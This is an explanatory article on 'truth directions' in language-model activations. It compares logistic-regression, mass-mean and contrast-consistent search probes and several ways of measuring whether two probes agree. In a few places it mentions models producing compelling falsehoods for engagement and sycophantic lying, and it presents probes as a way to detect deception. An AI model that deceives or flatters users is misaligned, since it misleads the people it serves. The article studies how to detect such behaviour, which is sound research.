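# Do Different Methods, Random Seeds and Language Models Find the Same Truth Direction?

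## What is a truth direction, and how do probes find one?

A truth direction is a line in a language model's internal activation space along which true and false statements separate. If such a line exists and can be located, a new statement's position on it indicates whether the statement is true, regardless of what the model goes on to write. This is useful because a model that learned to imitate human writing may repeat a common misconception, and one rewarded for keeping users engaged may produce something compelling but false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore proposed reading a model's activations instead of relying on its output. More recently, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes linear probes, the simple classifiers that read these activations, as a candidate tool for detecting deception.

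The term "truth direction" is purely geometric and does not imply that the model uses the direction or believes anything. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output.

Several methods can find a truth direction from a set of statements. They use different information and optimise different quantities, so they are not guaranteed to find the same direction.

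### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits text into tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the current list, computes something from it and adds the outcome back in. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes the rule as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

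where $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is that layer's computation. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. An activation is its value at one layer and one token position, a single vector. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model of Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. A ten-token sentence thus yields 320 activations, and anyone who wants to probe the sentence has to pick among them.

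Most work on truth directions uses the last token position. In models of this type, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last one can contain information from the entire sentence.

Choosing the layer is harder. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used patching. They ran a Llama 2 model on a true and a false version of a sentence, copied a single activation from one run into the other, and measured how far the model's output shifted between "TRUE" and "FALSE". Based on the results, they chose the full stop's activation at layer 15 for Llama-2-13B. Other researchers choose the layer where the variance between true and false statements is largest relative to the variance within each group. Poulis and colleagues fit a probe at every layer, while Burns and colleagues use the last layer by default.

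A linear probe assigns each activation $h$ a score

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b.$$

The dot product multiplies each number in $h$ by a weight and adds up the results. This in effect measures how far the activation lies along the direction $w$. The constant $b$ sets the cut-off. The direction of $w$, regardless of its length, is the candidate truth direction. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes as a general tool for image classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which measure the network without changing it.

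### The statements

Marks and Tegmark use "truth" to mean only the truth or falsehood of plain factual statements. They leave out answers to questions, insincere opinions, and false sentences that a model writes because a user asked for them. They work mainly with statement families, which are sets of true and false statements that share a topic and a sentence form.

| Family | Example | Truth value |
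|---|---|---|
| City locations | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. | true |
| City locations, negated | The city of Paris is not in France. | false |
| Spanish–English translations | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. | false |
| Translations, negated | The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'. | true |
| Number comparisons, "larger" | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | false |
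| Number comparisons, "smaller" | Fifty-two is smaller than ninety-one. | true |

For the false city statements, Marks and Tegmark drew each wrong country as often as it appears in the true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than one ending in another country. The negated families vary polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated) and help separate truth from plausibility. After "The city of Paris is not in", a model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. In Llama-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability is 0.85 for the city family and −0.63 for its negations. The datasets do not separate "true" from "widely believed" or "uncontroversial", a limit that Marks and Tegmark acknowledge.

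Burns and colleagues work with contrast pairs, two texts that differ in one respect so that one is true and the other false. They make a pair by answering a question both ways. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*). Whoever builds the pair need not know which answer is right. Burns and colleagues converted ten existing datasets to this form, including film reviews (positive or negative), news topics and story endings. Marks and Tegmark also make pairs from statement families, matching each city statement with its negation and "larger" comparisons with "smaller" ones.

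### Logistic regression

The logistic-regression probe needs a label for every training statement, $y_i = 1$ for true and $y_i = 0$ for false. In the version that Poulis and colleagues use, the first step subtracts the average training activation from each activation, giving $\tilde h_i$. The probe then converts a score into a probability,

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde h_i), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

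and training adjusts $w$ to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big].$$

The loss is large when the probe gives a high probability to a false statement or a low one to a true statement. It is also convex (bowl-shaped), so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, as Alain and Bengio note.

If some direction separates the training data perfectly, the loss keeps falling as $w$ grows longer, and no finite $w$ minimises it. Training then approaches the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. In practice, experimenters add a penalty on the length of $w$ or stop training at some point, and either choice can affect the resulting direction.

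### The mass-mean direction

A mass-mean probe uses the same labels and involves no optimisation. Take the mean activation $\mu_T$ of the true statements and the mean activation $\mu_F$ of the false ones, and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu_T - \mu_F.$$

Researchers also call this the difference of means. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists it and logistic regression as the two standard methods for extracting a concept direction of any kind. On centred activations, the plain probe is $p(h) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h)$.

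Marks and Tegmark also give a corrected version,

$$p(h) = \sigma(\theta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting from each one the mean of its own group. The matrix records how much activations vary along each dimension, and which dimensions vary together, for reasons other than truth. Multiplying by its inverse tilts the probe away from the noisy dimensions. The result is linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1936.

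A two-dimensional example shows how far the correction can tilt the direction. Suppose truth moves activations along the horizontal axis, while an unrelated feature, such as city size, moves them along the slanted direction $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ with variance 4. Every direction also has background noise of variance 1. The difference of means is then $(1, 0)$, the direction in which truth moves the activations. The corrected direction is proportional to $(3.56,\ -1.92)$, about 28 degrees away. It classifies better because tilting away from the unrelated feature reduces that feature's interference. So "the" truth direction can mean either the best direction for classifying or the direction of the average shift, and the two coincide only in special cases.

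Logistic regression finds a direction suited to classifying. Marks and Tegmark prove that this direction is proportional to the corrected one, $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, if both groups follow Gaussian distributions with equal covariance and data are unlimited. They apply the correction only when the test statements come from the same family as the training statements, and otherwise use plain $\theta$.

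The correction is harder to apply to real data. The family of negated translations has 354 statements, so its covariance matrix has rank at most 352 and has no inverse in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers must choose a substitute, such as a pseudo-inverse or the inverse of the matrix after adding a little variance in every dimension.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method of Burns and colleagues, uses no truth labels. It relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so their probabilities should sum to one.

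For each question $i$, the model reads the "Yes" text and the "No" text, giving activations $h_i^{Y}$ and $h_i^{N}$. Normalisation comes next. All the "Yes" texts share an ending, and so do all the "No" texts, which puts the activations in two clusters that have nothing to do with truth. A probe that merely recognised the word "Yes" would assign every pair the probabilities 1 and 0 and satisfy the logic perfectly. To block this, CCS subtracts each group's own mean:

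$$\tilde h_i^{Y} = h_i^{Y} - m^{Y}, \qquad \tilde h_i^{N} = h_i^{N} - m^{N}.$$

Burns and colleagues rescale the activations as well, a step they consider less essential. The probe $p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ then gives each pair two probabilities, $p_i^{Y}$ and $p_i^{N}$, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\underbrace{\big[p_i^{Y} - (1 - p_i^{N})\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} \;+\; \underbrace{\min\{p_i^{Y},\, p_i^{N}\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

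The loss needs both the consistency term and the confidence term. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every input is perfectly consistent, so its only penalty is 0.25 per pair from the confidence term. A probe that outputs 0 for every input has no confidence penalty but a consistency penalty of 1 per pair. A pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 has a consistency penalty of 0.04 and a confidence penalty of 0.09. To answer a question after training, CCS averages $p^{Y}$ and $1 - p^{N}$ and compares the result with 0.5.

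This objective does not determine the sign of the direction. Reversing the signs of $w$ and $b$ turns every probability $p$ into $1-p$, and the loss stays the same for any pair whose probabilities sum to one. (For other pairs, the confidence term slightly favours low probabilities, a bias that Farquhar and colleagues remove by making the loss symmetric.) CCS therefore sorts answers into two groups without identifying which group is true. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues try both options and keep the more accurate one, so this last step uses labels. They also sketch a way to identify the groups without labels. If two statements fall in opposite groups, one is true and the other false, so the sentence joining them with "and" must be false, and the group it falls in is the false group. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) extracts an axis directly from the differences between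 paired activations, and the sign of that axis is also undetermined without labels.

The CCS loss is not convex, so the direction training finds can depend on where it starts. Burns and colleagues start from a random vector of length one, train for 1,000 passes over the data, repeat this ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss.

CCS is unsupervised in that it needs no truth labels. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* observes that someone must still construct a dataset with clear positive and negative cases.

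### A unique solution and a shared one

Proving whether an objective has a single solution doesn't establish whether the methods people run on hundreds or thousands of statements find the same direction. Answering that second question requires experiments, and their results don't settle the mathematical question either.

The mass-mean formula and logistic regression with a penalty on the squared length of $w$ each return exactly one direction for a given dataset. Yet in the two-dimensional case above, the mass-mean direction is 28 degrees from the one that logistic regression would approach on Gaussian data. For CCS, by contrast, Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes/no feature of the questions can reach the optimal loss, though a linear probe may be unable to express that feature. Runs of CCS could still converge on the same direction in practice if one feature stands out enough in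 the activations.

Systems biologists, who often fit equations to sparse measurements, have names for this distinction. In *On structural and practical identifiability*, Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021) call a parameter structurally identifiable if the form of the model would allow only one value given perfect data. They call it practically identifiable if real data, which are finite and noisy, give it a confidence interval of finite size. The field has no agreed mathematical definition of practical identifiability, according to *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025).

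As a working definition, a truth direction is practically identifiable if finite data and reasonable choices of method and seed lead to the same direction, up to sign and small error. The vector's length doesn't matter either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) studies vectors that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, and it likewise counts a vector and any non-zero multiple of it as one direction.

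The definition matters in practice to anyone who wants to read a model's knowledge from its activations. The interesting statements are those whose truth nobody has checked. If two directions fit the labelled data equally well but disagree about an unchecked statement, the reading depends on how the experimenter found the direction. Four comparisons test how much this happens.

One comparison changes the method and holds the model, layer and statements fixed. Even then, the resulting directions may not be directly comparable. For example, Burns and colleagues fit their logistic regression to the two activations from each contrast pair, joined end to end. The resulting vector has twice as many dimensions as a CCS direction, so we can't measure the angle between them without refitting one of the probes.

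Another comparison changes only the random seed. For CCS, the seed sets the starting direction; for the supervised probes, it mainly affects which training statements are chosen. *Variational autoencoder for inference of nonlinear mixed effect models* (2026) uses the same check on biological models, restarting the fit from different random values to see whether the results converge. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which covers methods for splitting a network into parts, treats convergence across seeds as suggestive evidence that a method has found the right objects, but ranks it below faithfulness to the network's real mechanisms.

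Comparing directions fitted to different sets of statements comes closest to practical use, because a probe fitted to statements about cities and countries will have to classify statements about other topics. If the direction changes with the topic, it may track something narrower than truth, such as the close association between "Beijing" and "China".

The remaining comparison, between language models, requires a way to translate one model's activation space into another's. Two models' activations can differ in length, and even when the lengths match, the hundredth number in one model's activations has no particular relation to the hundredth number in the other's.

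## How is agreement between two probes measured?

Some measures of agreement compare the probes' directions, and others compare the probes' outputs on statements. The two kinds can give very different results for the same pair of probes, so a claim that two truth directions "agree" or "differ" means little unless we know which measure was used.

### Cosine similarity

The most common measure is the cosine of the angle between two directions:

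$$\cos(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A \cdot w_B}{\lVert w_A\rVert\,\lVert w_B\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity between two probes' directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For methods that leave the sign of the direction undetermined, such as CCS, only the absolute value matters.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Their cosine averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, as *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives. At 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.016. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), which compares directions found in text with directions found in images, therefore treats a cosine more than two standard deviations (about 0.03)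 from zero as above chance.

Exceeding the cosine expected of random directions is a low bar. A cosine of 0.10 is more than six standard deviations from zero, yet the two directions are 84 degrees apart. The bar is also wrong for directions built from real activations, because activations vary far more along some dimensions than others. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured this on Qwen3-14B by comparing a difference-of-means direction from 128 pairs of texts with three kinds of random direction, 320 of each. The cosines had a standard deviation of 0.014 for directions drawn from the whole space, as the formula predicts, and 0.34 for directions drawn from the eight dimensions along which activations vary most. For directions rebuilt from the same pairs after randomly swapping the labels within each pair, the standard deviation was 0.58, and a quarter of the cosines exceeded 0.5.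 So two directions made from the same texts can have a substantial cosine even if the labels contributed nothing.

Cosines also depend on how the coordinates are scaled. Many experimenters divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting a probe, and they must convert the probe's direction back to the original units before comparing it with one fitted to raw activations. In raw activations, a few coordinates take very large values and can dominate the cosine. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports raw cosines from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which part of the data was used, and does not interpret them.

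The more basic limitation is that two directions with a low cosine can still perform equally well. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of how language models fail on medical questions, probe directions had cosines of 0.23 to 0.54 with difference-based directions. Both kinds of direction sorted failures into three types about equally well, with accuracies of 51.2% and 51.5%.

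### Two accurate probes 56 degrees apart

A variant of the earlier two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose truth shifts activations by ±1 along the first axis, so true statements centre on $(1, 0)$ and false ones on $(-1, 0)$. An unrelated feature moves activations along a line at 30 degrees to that axis, with standard deviation 0.5, and background noise has standard deviation 0.1 in every direction. The feature's variation and the noise are both Gaussian, and the two groups of statements are equally large.

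The unrelated feature lies along $(0.866,\ 0.5)$. The covariance within each group is therefore

$$\Sigma_w = 0.25\begin{pmatrix}0.75 & 0.433\\ 0.433 & 0.25\end{pmatrix} + 0.01\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.1975 & 0.1083\\ 0.1083 & 0.0725\end{pmatrix}.$$

The mass-mean direction is $(1, 0)$. The optimal linear direction is $\Sigma_w^{-1}(1,0)^\top$, which is proportional to $(0.0725,\ -0.1083)$, or $(0.556,\ -0.831)$ when scaled to length one. Since the mass-mean direction is the first axis, the cosine between the two is this vector's first coordinate, 0.556, which gives an angle of 56 degrees.

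With the cut-off at zero, a probe's accuracy is $\Phi(\text{shift}/\text{standard deviation})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the shift and standard deviation are both measured along the probe's direction.

- **Mass-mean.** The shift is 1 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.1975} = 0.444$. The ratio is 2.25, so accuracy is 98.8%.
- **Optimal.** The shift is only 0.556, but the standard deviation is 0.105. The ratio is 5.28, and the probe makes fewer than one error in ten million.

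The optimal direction captures only slightly more than half of the truth signal, but almost none of the unrelated feature. A reader might conclude that the two methods had found different things if they saw only the cosine, or the same thing if they saw only the accuracies.

### Agreement on individual statements

Another approach is to run both probes on the same statements and count how often they give the same answer. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) uses this kind of agreement rate to compare a probe with the answer the model chooses. In the two-dimensional case the probes agree on 98.8% of statements.

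Raw agreement is hard to interpret because accurate probes have to agree most of the time. Two probes that are each 95% accurate, with unrelated errors, give the same verdict on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ of statements. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

If those two probes agreed on 97% of statements, kappa would be $(0.97 - 0.905)/0.095 = 0.68$, so they would share many of their errors. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains that kappa is undefined when both classifiers are perfect and can't be high when their accuracies differ a lot. In the two-dimensional case, kappa is practically zero despite the 98.8% agreement, because only one of the probes makes errors.

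Scores contain more information than true-or-false verdicts. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) correlates two classifiers' scores across the items within each category, so the result isn't inflated merely because both classifiers can tell the categories apart. The method was designed to compare brains with image-recognition networks. Classifiers reading the visual cortex of two macaques reached accuracies of 94% and 92%, but their scores had a correlation of only about 0.57. In the two-dimensional case, the two probes agree about which statements are true, but the correlation among true statements alone is 0.43, so they largely disagree about which of those statements score highest.

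All of these numbers measure agreement only on the test set. If the unrelated feature hardly varies there, two probes can agree almost perfectly and still disagree on statements where it does vary.

### Transfer AUROC

For that reason, researchers often train a probe on one set of statements and test it on another. They usually report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. If scores within each group are Gaussian, there is a simple formula for it:

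$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad s = \frac{w^\top \delta}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_w w}},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two group means and $s$ is the probe's signal-to-noise ratio. The mass-mean probe above has $s = 2/0.444 = 4.50$ and an AUROC of 0.9993.

AUROC ignores the cut-off, which helps when a new topic shifts all activations by the same amount. But it also means that a probe can have an AUROC of 1 and still classify every statement in the new set as true. A probe trained on set A may also work on set B even if one trained on B fails on A. The main limitation is that high transfer shows only that a direction works on the new statements, not that the two probes share a direction. In the two-dimensional case, both probes would pass the test on new statements of the same kind, even though their directions are 56 degrees apart.

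### The covariance-weighted cosine

The plain cosine counts every dimension equally, whether or not activations vary along it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, weight it by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\;\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

The Mahalanobis cosine similarity, or covariance-weighted cosine, is the covariance between two probes' scores divided by the product of the scores' standard deviations. It is therefore the ordinary correlation between the scores over all the test statements, true and false together.

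Ying and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes on several datasets of true and false or honest and dishonest text, using activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For each pair of datasets, they compared the cosine similarity of the two probes' directions with the AUROC of one probe on the other's data. A linear fit on the covariance-weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. Plain cosines were near zero for most pairs, including some where the probe transferred almost perfectly. For example, a probe trained on statements true by definition reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

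The gap arises because the plain cosine fully counts a probe's weights along dimensions where the activations barely vary. Activations in these datasets have 8,192 dimensions, but Ying and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 or 200 of them account for most of the variation. A probe's weights along the rest have almost no effect on its scores, so training barely constrains them.

For example, suppose two probes both put weight 1 on one dimension with variance 1. Each also puts random weights of ±0.05, unrelated to the other probe's, on 4,000 dimensions with variance 0.0001. The random weights add $4{,}000 \times 0.05^2 = 10$ to each probe's squared length, so the plain cosine is about $1/11 = 0.09$. After weighting by variance, they add only 0.001 and the cosine is about 0.999, which reflects that the two probes classify these data almost identically.

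Ying and colleagues also tested the measure on simulated data with 500 to 1,000 dimensions, where a few dimensions held most of the variation. They trained one probe, built others at various angles to it and evaluated all of them on the same test set. They repeated this for five distributions, from a plain Gaussian to skewed distributions with frequent extreme values. $R^2$ was between 0.957 and 0.999 for the covariance-weighted cosine, and between 0.012 and 0.553 for the ordinary cosine. The simulations were designed to have few effective dimensions, so they support the explanation but don't show that it accounts for the whole gap in Llama.

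Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, then repeated the comparison on other models and concepts. Their $R^2$ values were:

| Model and datasets | Covariance-weighted cosine | Plain cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, author or subject gender | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language benchmarks | 0.94 | 0.06 |
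| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.99 | 0.66 |

They also proved why the relationship is so close to a straight line. Let $z$ be the highest signal-to-noise ratio that any direction can reach on the test data. For two equally large groups, the covariance-weighted cosine between a probe with ratio $s$ and the optimal direction is

$$\cos_\Sigma = \frac{s}{z}\sqrt{\frac{1 + z^2/4}{1 + s^2/4}}.$$

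For a given dataset, this depends only on $s$, and so does AUROC if scores are Gaussian. Both are S-shaped functions of $s$, similar enough that plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

The proof makes the $R^2$ of 0.98 less surprising. When a probe has a high covariance-weighted cosine with the best probe for a dataset, this means little more than that the first probe classifies that dataset well. It isn't independent evidence that two methods have found the same line in activation space. Computing the cosine also doesn't save any labelling, because it requires the direction fitted to labelled test data.

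In the two-dimensional case, the covariance over all statements is the within-group covariance plus the spread between the two groups, which adds 1 to the top-left entry:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1.1975 & 0.1083\\ 0.1083 & 0.0725\end{pmatrix}.$$

For $w_A = (1, 0)$ and $w_B = (0.556, -0.831)$, the numerator is $1.1975 \times 0.556 - 0.1083 \times 0.831 = 0.576$. The two square roots are $\sqrt{1.1975} = 1.094$ and $\sqrt{0.3208} = 0.566$. The result is $0.576/(1.094 \times 0.566) = 0.93$, whereas the plain cosine is 0.56. With $s = 4.50$ and $z = 10.56$, the closed form gives the same value as the full calculation, 0.93.

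The result depends on the choice of covariance. With $\Sigma_w$ in place of $\Sigma$, it drops to 0.43, the correlation found above among true statements alone. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte found that the same substitution lowered $R^2$ from 0.98 to 0.83 on Llama-3.3-70B. Using a mass-mean direction as the reference lowered it to 0.79, because that direction can be far from optimal. This is a problem for comparisons between supervised methods, where the mass-mean probe is usually one of the two.

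The covariance-weighted cosine also depends on the test data. Suppose the unrelated feature varies four times as much in a new set of statements, with a standard deviation of 2. The two directions are unchanged, so their plain cosine is still 0.56, but their covariance-weighted cosine falls to 0.68. The mass-mean probe's accuracy falls to 72%, while the other probe's stays above 99.9%. Reports of a covariance-weighted cosine should therefore name the dataset used to compute the covariance.

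### Angles between subspaces

If truth occupies several dimensions, two methods may find the same subspace but choose different directions within it. The cosine between those directions would then understate their agreement, so researchers usually compute principal angles between the subspaces instead. If $U_A$ and $U_B$ are matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the respective subspaces, the singular values of $U_A^\top U_B$ are the cosines of the principal angles. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) explains that the first angle is between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, and the next is between the closest pair perpendicular to the first pair.

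Researchers often average the squared cosines into a single overlap score between 0 and 1. Two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space score $k/d$ on average. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared four-dimensional subspaces in 5,120 dimensions, where chance is 0.00078. The subspaces for a model's persona, fitted separately in different domains, scored 0.513, over 600 times chance. Subspaces for writing style scored 0.801, so a score far above chance did not distinguish persona from an ordinary feature of the text. Comparing a score with those of other concepts is often more informative than comparing it with chance.

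The average also doesn't show how the overlap is distributed. It is 0.5 for two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular (squared cosines of 1 and 0), but also for two planes that share no direction and whose principal angles are both 45 degrees (squared cosines of 0.5 and 0.5). Like the plain cosine, principal angles don't account for how activations vary. Park and colleagues compared the subspace that predicts the correct answer with the one that predicts the model's answer. In late layers, the mean angle approached 90 degrees, close to the 88.7 degrees of random subspaces. But when they projected activations onto the two subspaces, a similarity index for the projections stayed between 0.4 and 0.8, compared with about 0.2 at most for random subspaces.

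### Erasing one direction

Another kind of test removes one probe's direction from the activations and checks whether the other probe still works. If the other probe fails, both may have relied on the same thing, depending on which direction the experimenter removed.

*LEACE* (2023), which introduced a widely used erasure method, proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. Erasure must therefore remove the difference between the class means to disable all linear probes. For true and false statements, this difference is the mass-mean direction, as Marks and Tegmark also note. Removing any other single direction by ordinary projection leaves some of the difference, which a linear probe can use.

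In the two-dimensional case, the result depends on which probe's direction is projected out. Projecting out the mass-mean direction leaves only the second coordinate, where true and false statements have the same average, and the optimal probe's accuracy falls from nearly 100% to 50%. When the optimal direction is projected out instead, the mass-mean probe still classifies 94.9% of statements correctly. The first result suggests that the probes share a direction and the second suggests that they don't, although the angle between them is the same in both cases.

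Erasing a mass-mean direction is mathematically guaranteed to disable a logistic-regression probe fitted to the same statements, so this result doesn't show how similar the two directions are. The test is more informative across datasets, because the difference of means can differ between them and no theorem then determines the result.

### The noise ceiling

Every direction comes from a finite sample of statements, and another sample would give a somewhat different one. There is no reason to expect two methods' directions to be more similar than the directions each method finds on different samples. Neuroscientists call such a limit a noise ceiling. If a method's directions from two separate samples have a cosine of 0.6, then a cosine of 0.6 with another method's direction may mean that the two methods differ only because of sampling noise.

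The standard way to estimate the ceiling is to split the statements randomly into two halves, fit a direction to each half and take the cosine between the two directions, then average over many such splits. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) does this for sentiment directions and keeps all texts on one topic in the same half. Otherwise the halves would share topics, which would inflate their agreement.

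Each half has only half the data, so its direction is noisier than one fitted to the full set. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the agreement $g$ that two full-sized samples would show from the split-half agreement $r$:

$$g(r) = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

The formula follows from a model in which a fitted direction is a fixed signal of squared length $S$ plus independent noise of squared length $N$. Independent noise vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so two fitted directions have a cosine of about $S/(S+N)$. Halving the data doubles $N$, so directions fitted on separate halves have a cosine of $r = S/(S+2N)$. Substituting this $r$ into the formula gives $S/(S+N)$, the cosine for directions fitted on the full data.

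If two methods have the same underlying direction and independent noise, their expected cosine is

$$\sqrt{g(r_A)\,g(r_B)}.$$

If two methods have split-half agreements of 0.60 and 0.50, the corrected values are 0.75 and 0.67, and the ceiling is 0.71. An observed cosine of 0.65 between the methods would then be 92% of the expected maximum. Without the ceiling, the same cosine would look like a 49-degree difference between the methods.

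The ceiling assumes that the two methods' noise is independent. Two methods fitted to the same statements are affected by the same quirks of that sample, so their cosine can exceed the ceiling. Said and colleagues found something similar when they compared original texts with versions translated into English and back. All fifteen cosines exceeded the calculated reference. It is cleaner to fit one method to one half of the statements and the other method to the other half, then compare that cosine with each method's split-half agreement.

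A high ceiling doesn't show that a direction represents the intended concept, because directions fitted to samples with the same flaw will also agree. In one of the same experiments, on Yoruba texts, the layer with the best split-half agreement reached 0.943, but its sentiment direction had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length.

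## Do the supervised methods find the same direction?

Logistic regression and the mass-mean method both use labelled statements, but they compute a direction differently, so their directions may not agree. In experiments, the two directions usually classify statements about equally well. They differ more in how a model's output changes when its activations are pushed along them, and in how much they vary from one sample of texts to the next. Few researchers have reported the angle between the two truth directions.

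### Why logistic regression tilts and the mass-mean direction does not

As the earlier two-dimensional examples showed, logistic regression's direction tilts away from an unrelated feature, such as city size, that moves activations partly along the truth direction.

The mass-mean direction doesn't tilt. If large cities are as common among the true statements as among the false ones, city size has the same average in both groups and cancels in the subtraction, leaving only the shift due to truth. Marks and Tegmark therefore consider the mass-mean direction the better estimate of the direction in which a model represents truth, even where logistic regression would classify better.

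The best direction for classifying statements is not necessarily the best one for changing a model's behaviour. Changing behaviour requires the direction in which activations move when a statement goes from false to true. In the example with probes 56 degrees apart, if we move the average false activation along the optimal classifying direction until it scores the same as the average true one, it covers only 31% of the distance between the two means. It also moves 3.4 standard deviations sideways, into a region where hardly any real statements lie.

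This argument assumes that the other feature is equally common in both groups. If it isn't, the difference of means includes it. For example, a true city statement usually names a city and a country that are closely associated, so a mass-mean direction fitted to such statements points partly towards "close association". Adding the negated statements helps, because "The city of Paris is not in France" has the association but is false. Logistic regression can also tilt away from association, but only if the training data include false statements with the association or true statements without it.

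The penalty on the length of $w$ also affects the angle between the two methods. At $w = 0$, a logistic-regression probe gives every statement a probability of one half. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the gradient of its loss there is

$$\nabla L(0) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(y_i - \tfrac12\right)\tilde h_i = -\tfrac14(\mu_T - \mu_F).$$

Adding a strong penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ keeps $w$ close to zero, so the solution is approximately $(\mu_T - \mu_F)/4\lambda$, which points in the mass-mean direction. As the penalty weakens, the solution tilts away from that direction. In the two-dimensional example, the angle between the two methods' directions is close to zero with a very strong penalty and 56 degrees with none. If the experimenter first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, the direction under a strong penalty instead approaches the difference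 of means with each coordinate divided by its variance.

Logistic regression thus finds a range of directions, depending on the penalty, and the choice among them can affect conclusions. Ying and colleagues tried six penalties from $10^{-6}$ to $10^4$ on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and chose $10^{-4}$. They report that further training after pretraining makes probes for sycophantic lying (agreeing with a user against the model's own earlier answer) less similar to probes for other kinds of truth. In Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, this effect appeared only when they raised the penalty from $10^{-4}$ to 1.

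### Accuracy

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one or two statement families and averaged their accuracy over the other datasets. Mass-mean probes did worse than logistic regression on Llama-2-7B and about as well on Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B. On the two larger models, every method they trained on "larger" and "smaller" number comparisons was over 95% accurate on Spanish–English translations.

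More recent comparisons tend to favour logistic regression slightly. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared probes based on logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (which looks for the widest gap between the groups), mass-mean, and a small neural network. They used four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, training the probes on 80% of each dataset and testing them on the rest. Logistic regression and the support vector machine were the most accurate. Mass-mean probes were reasonably accurate, and the neural network did worse despite its greater flexibility.

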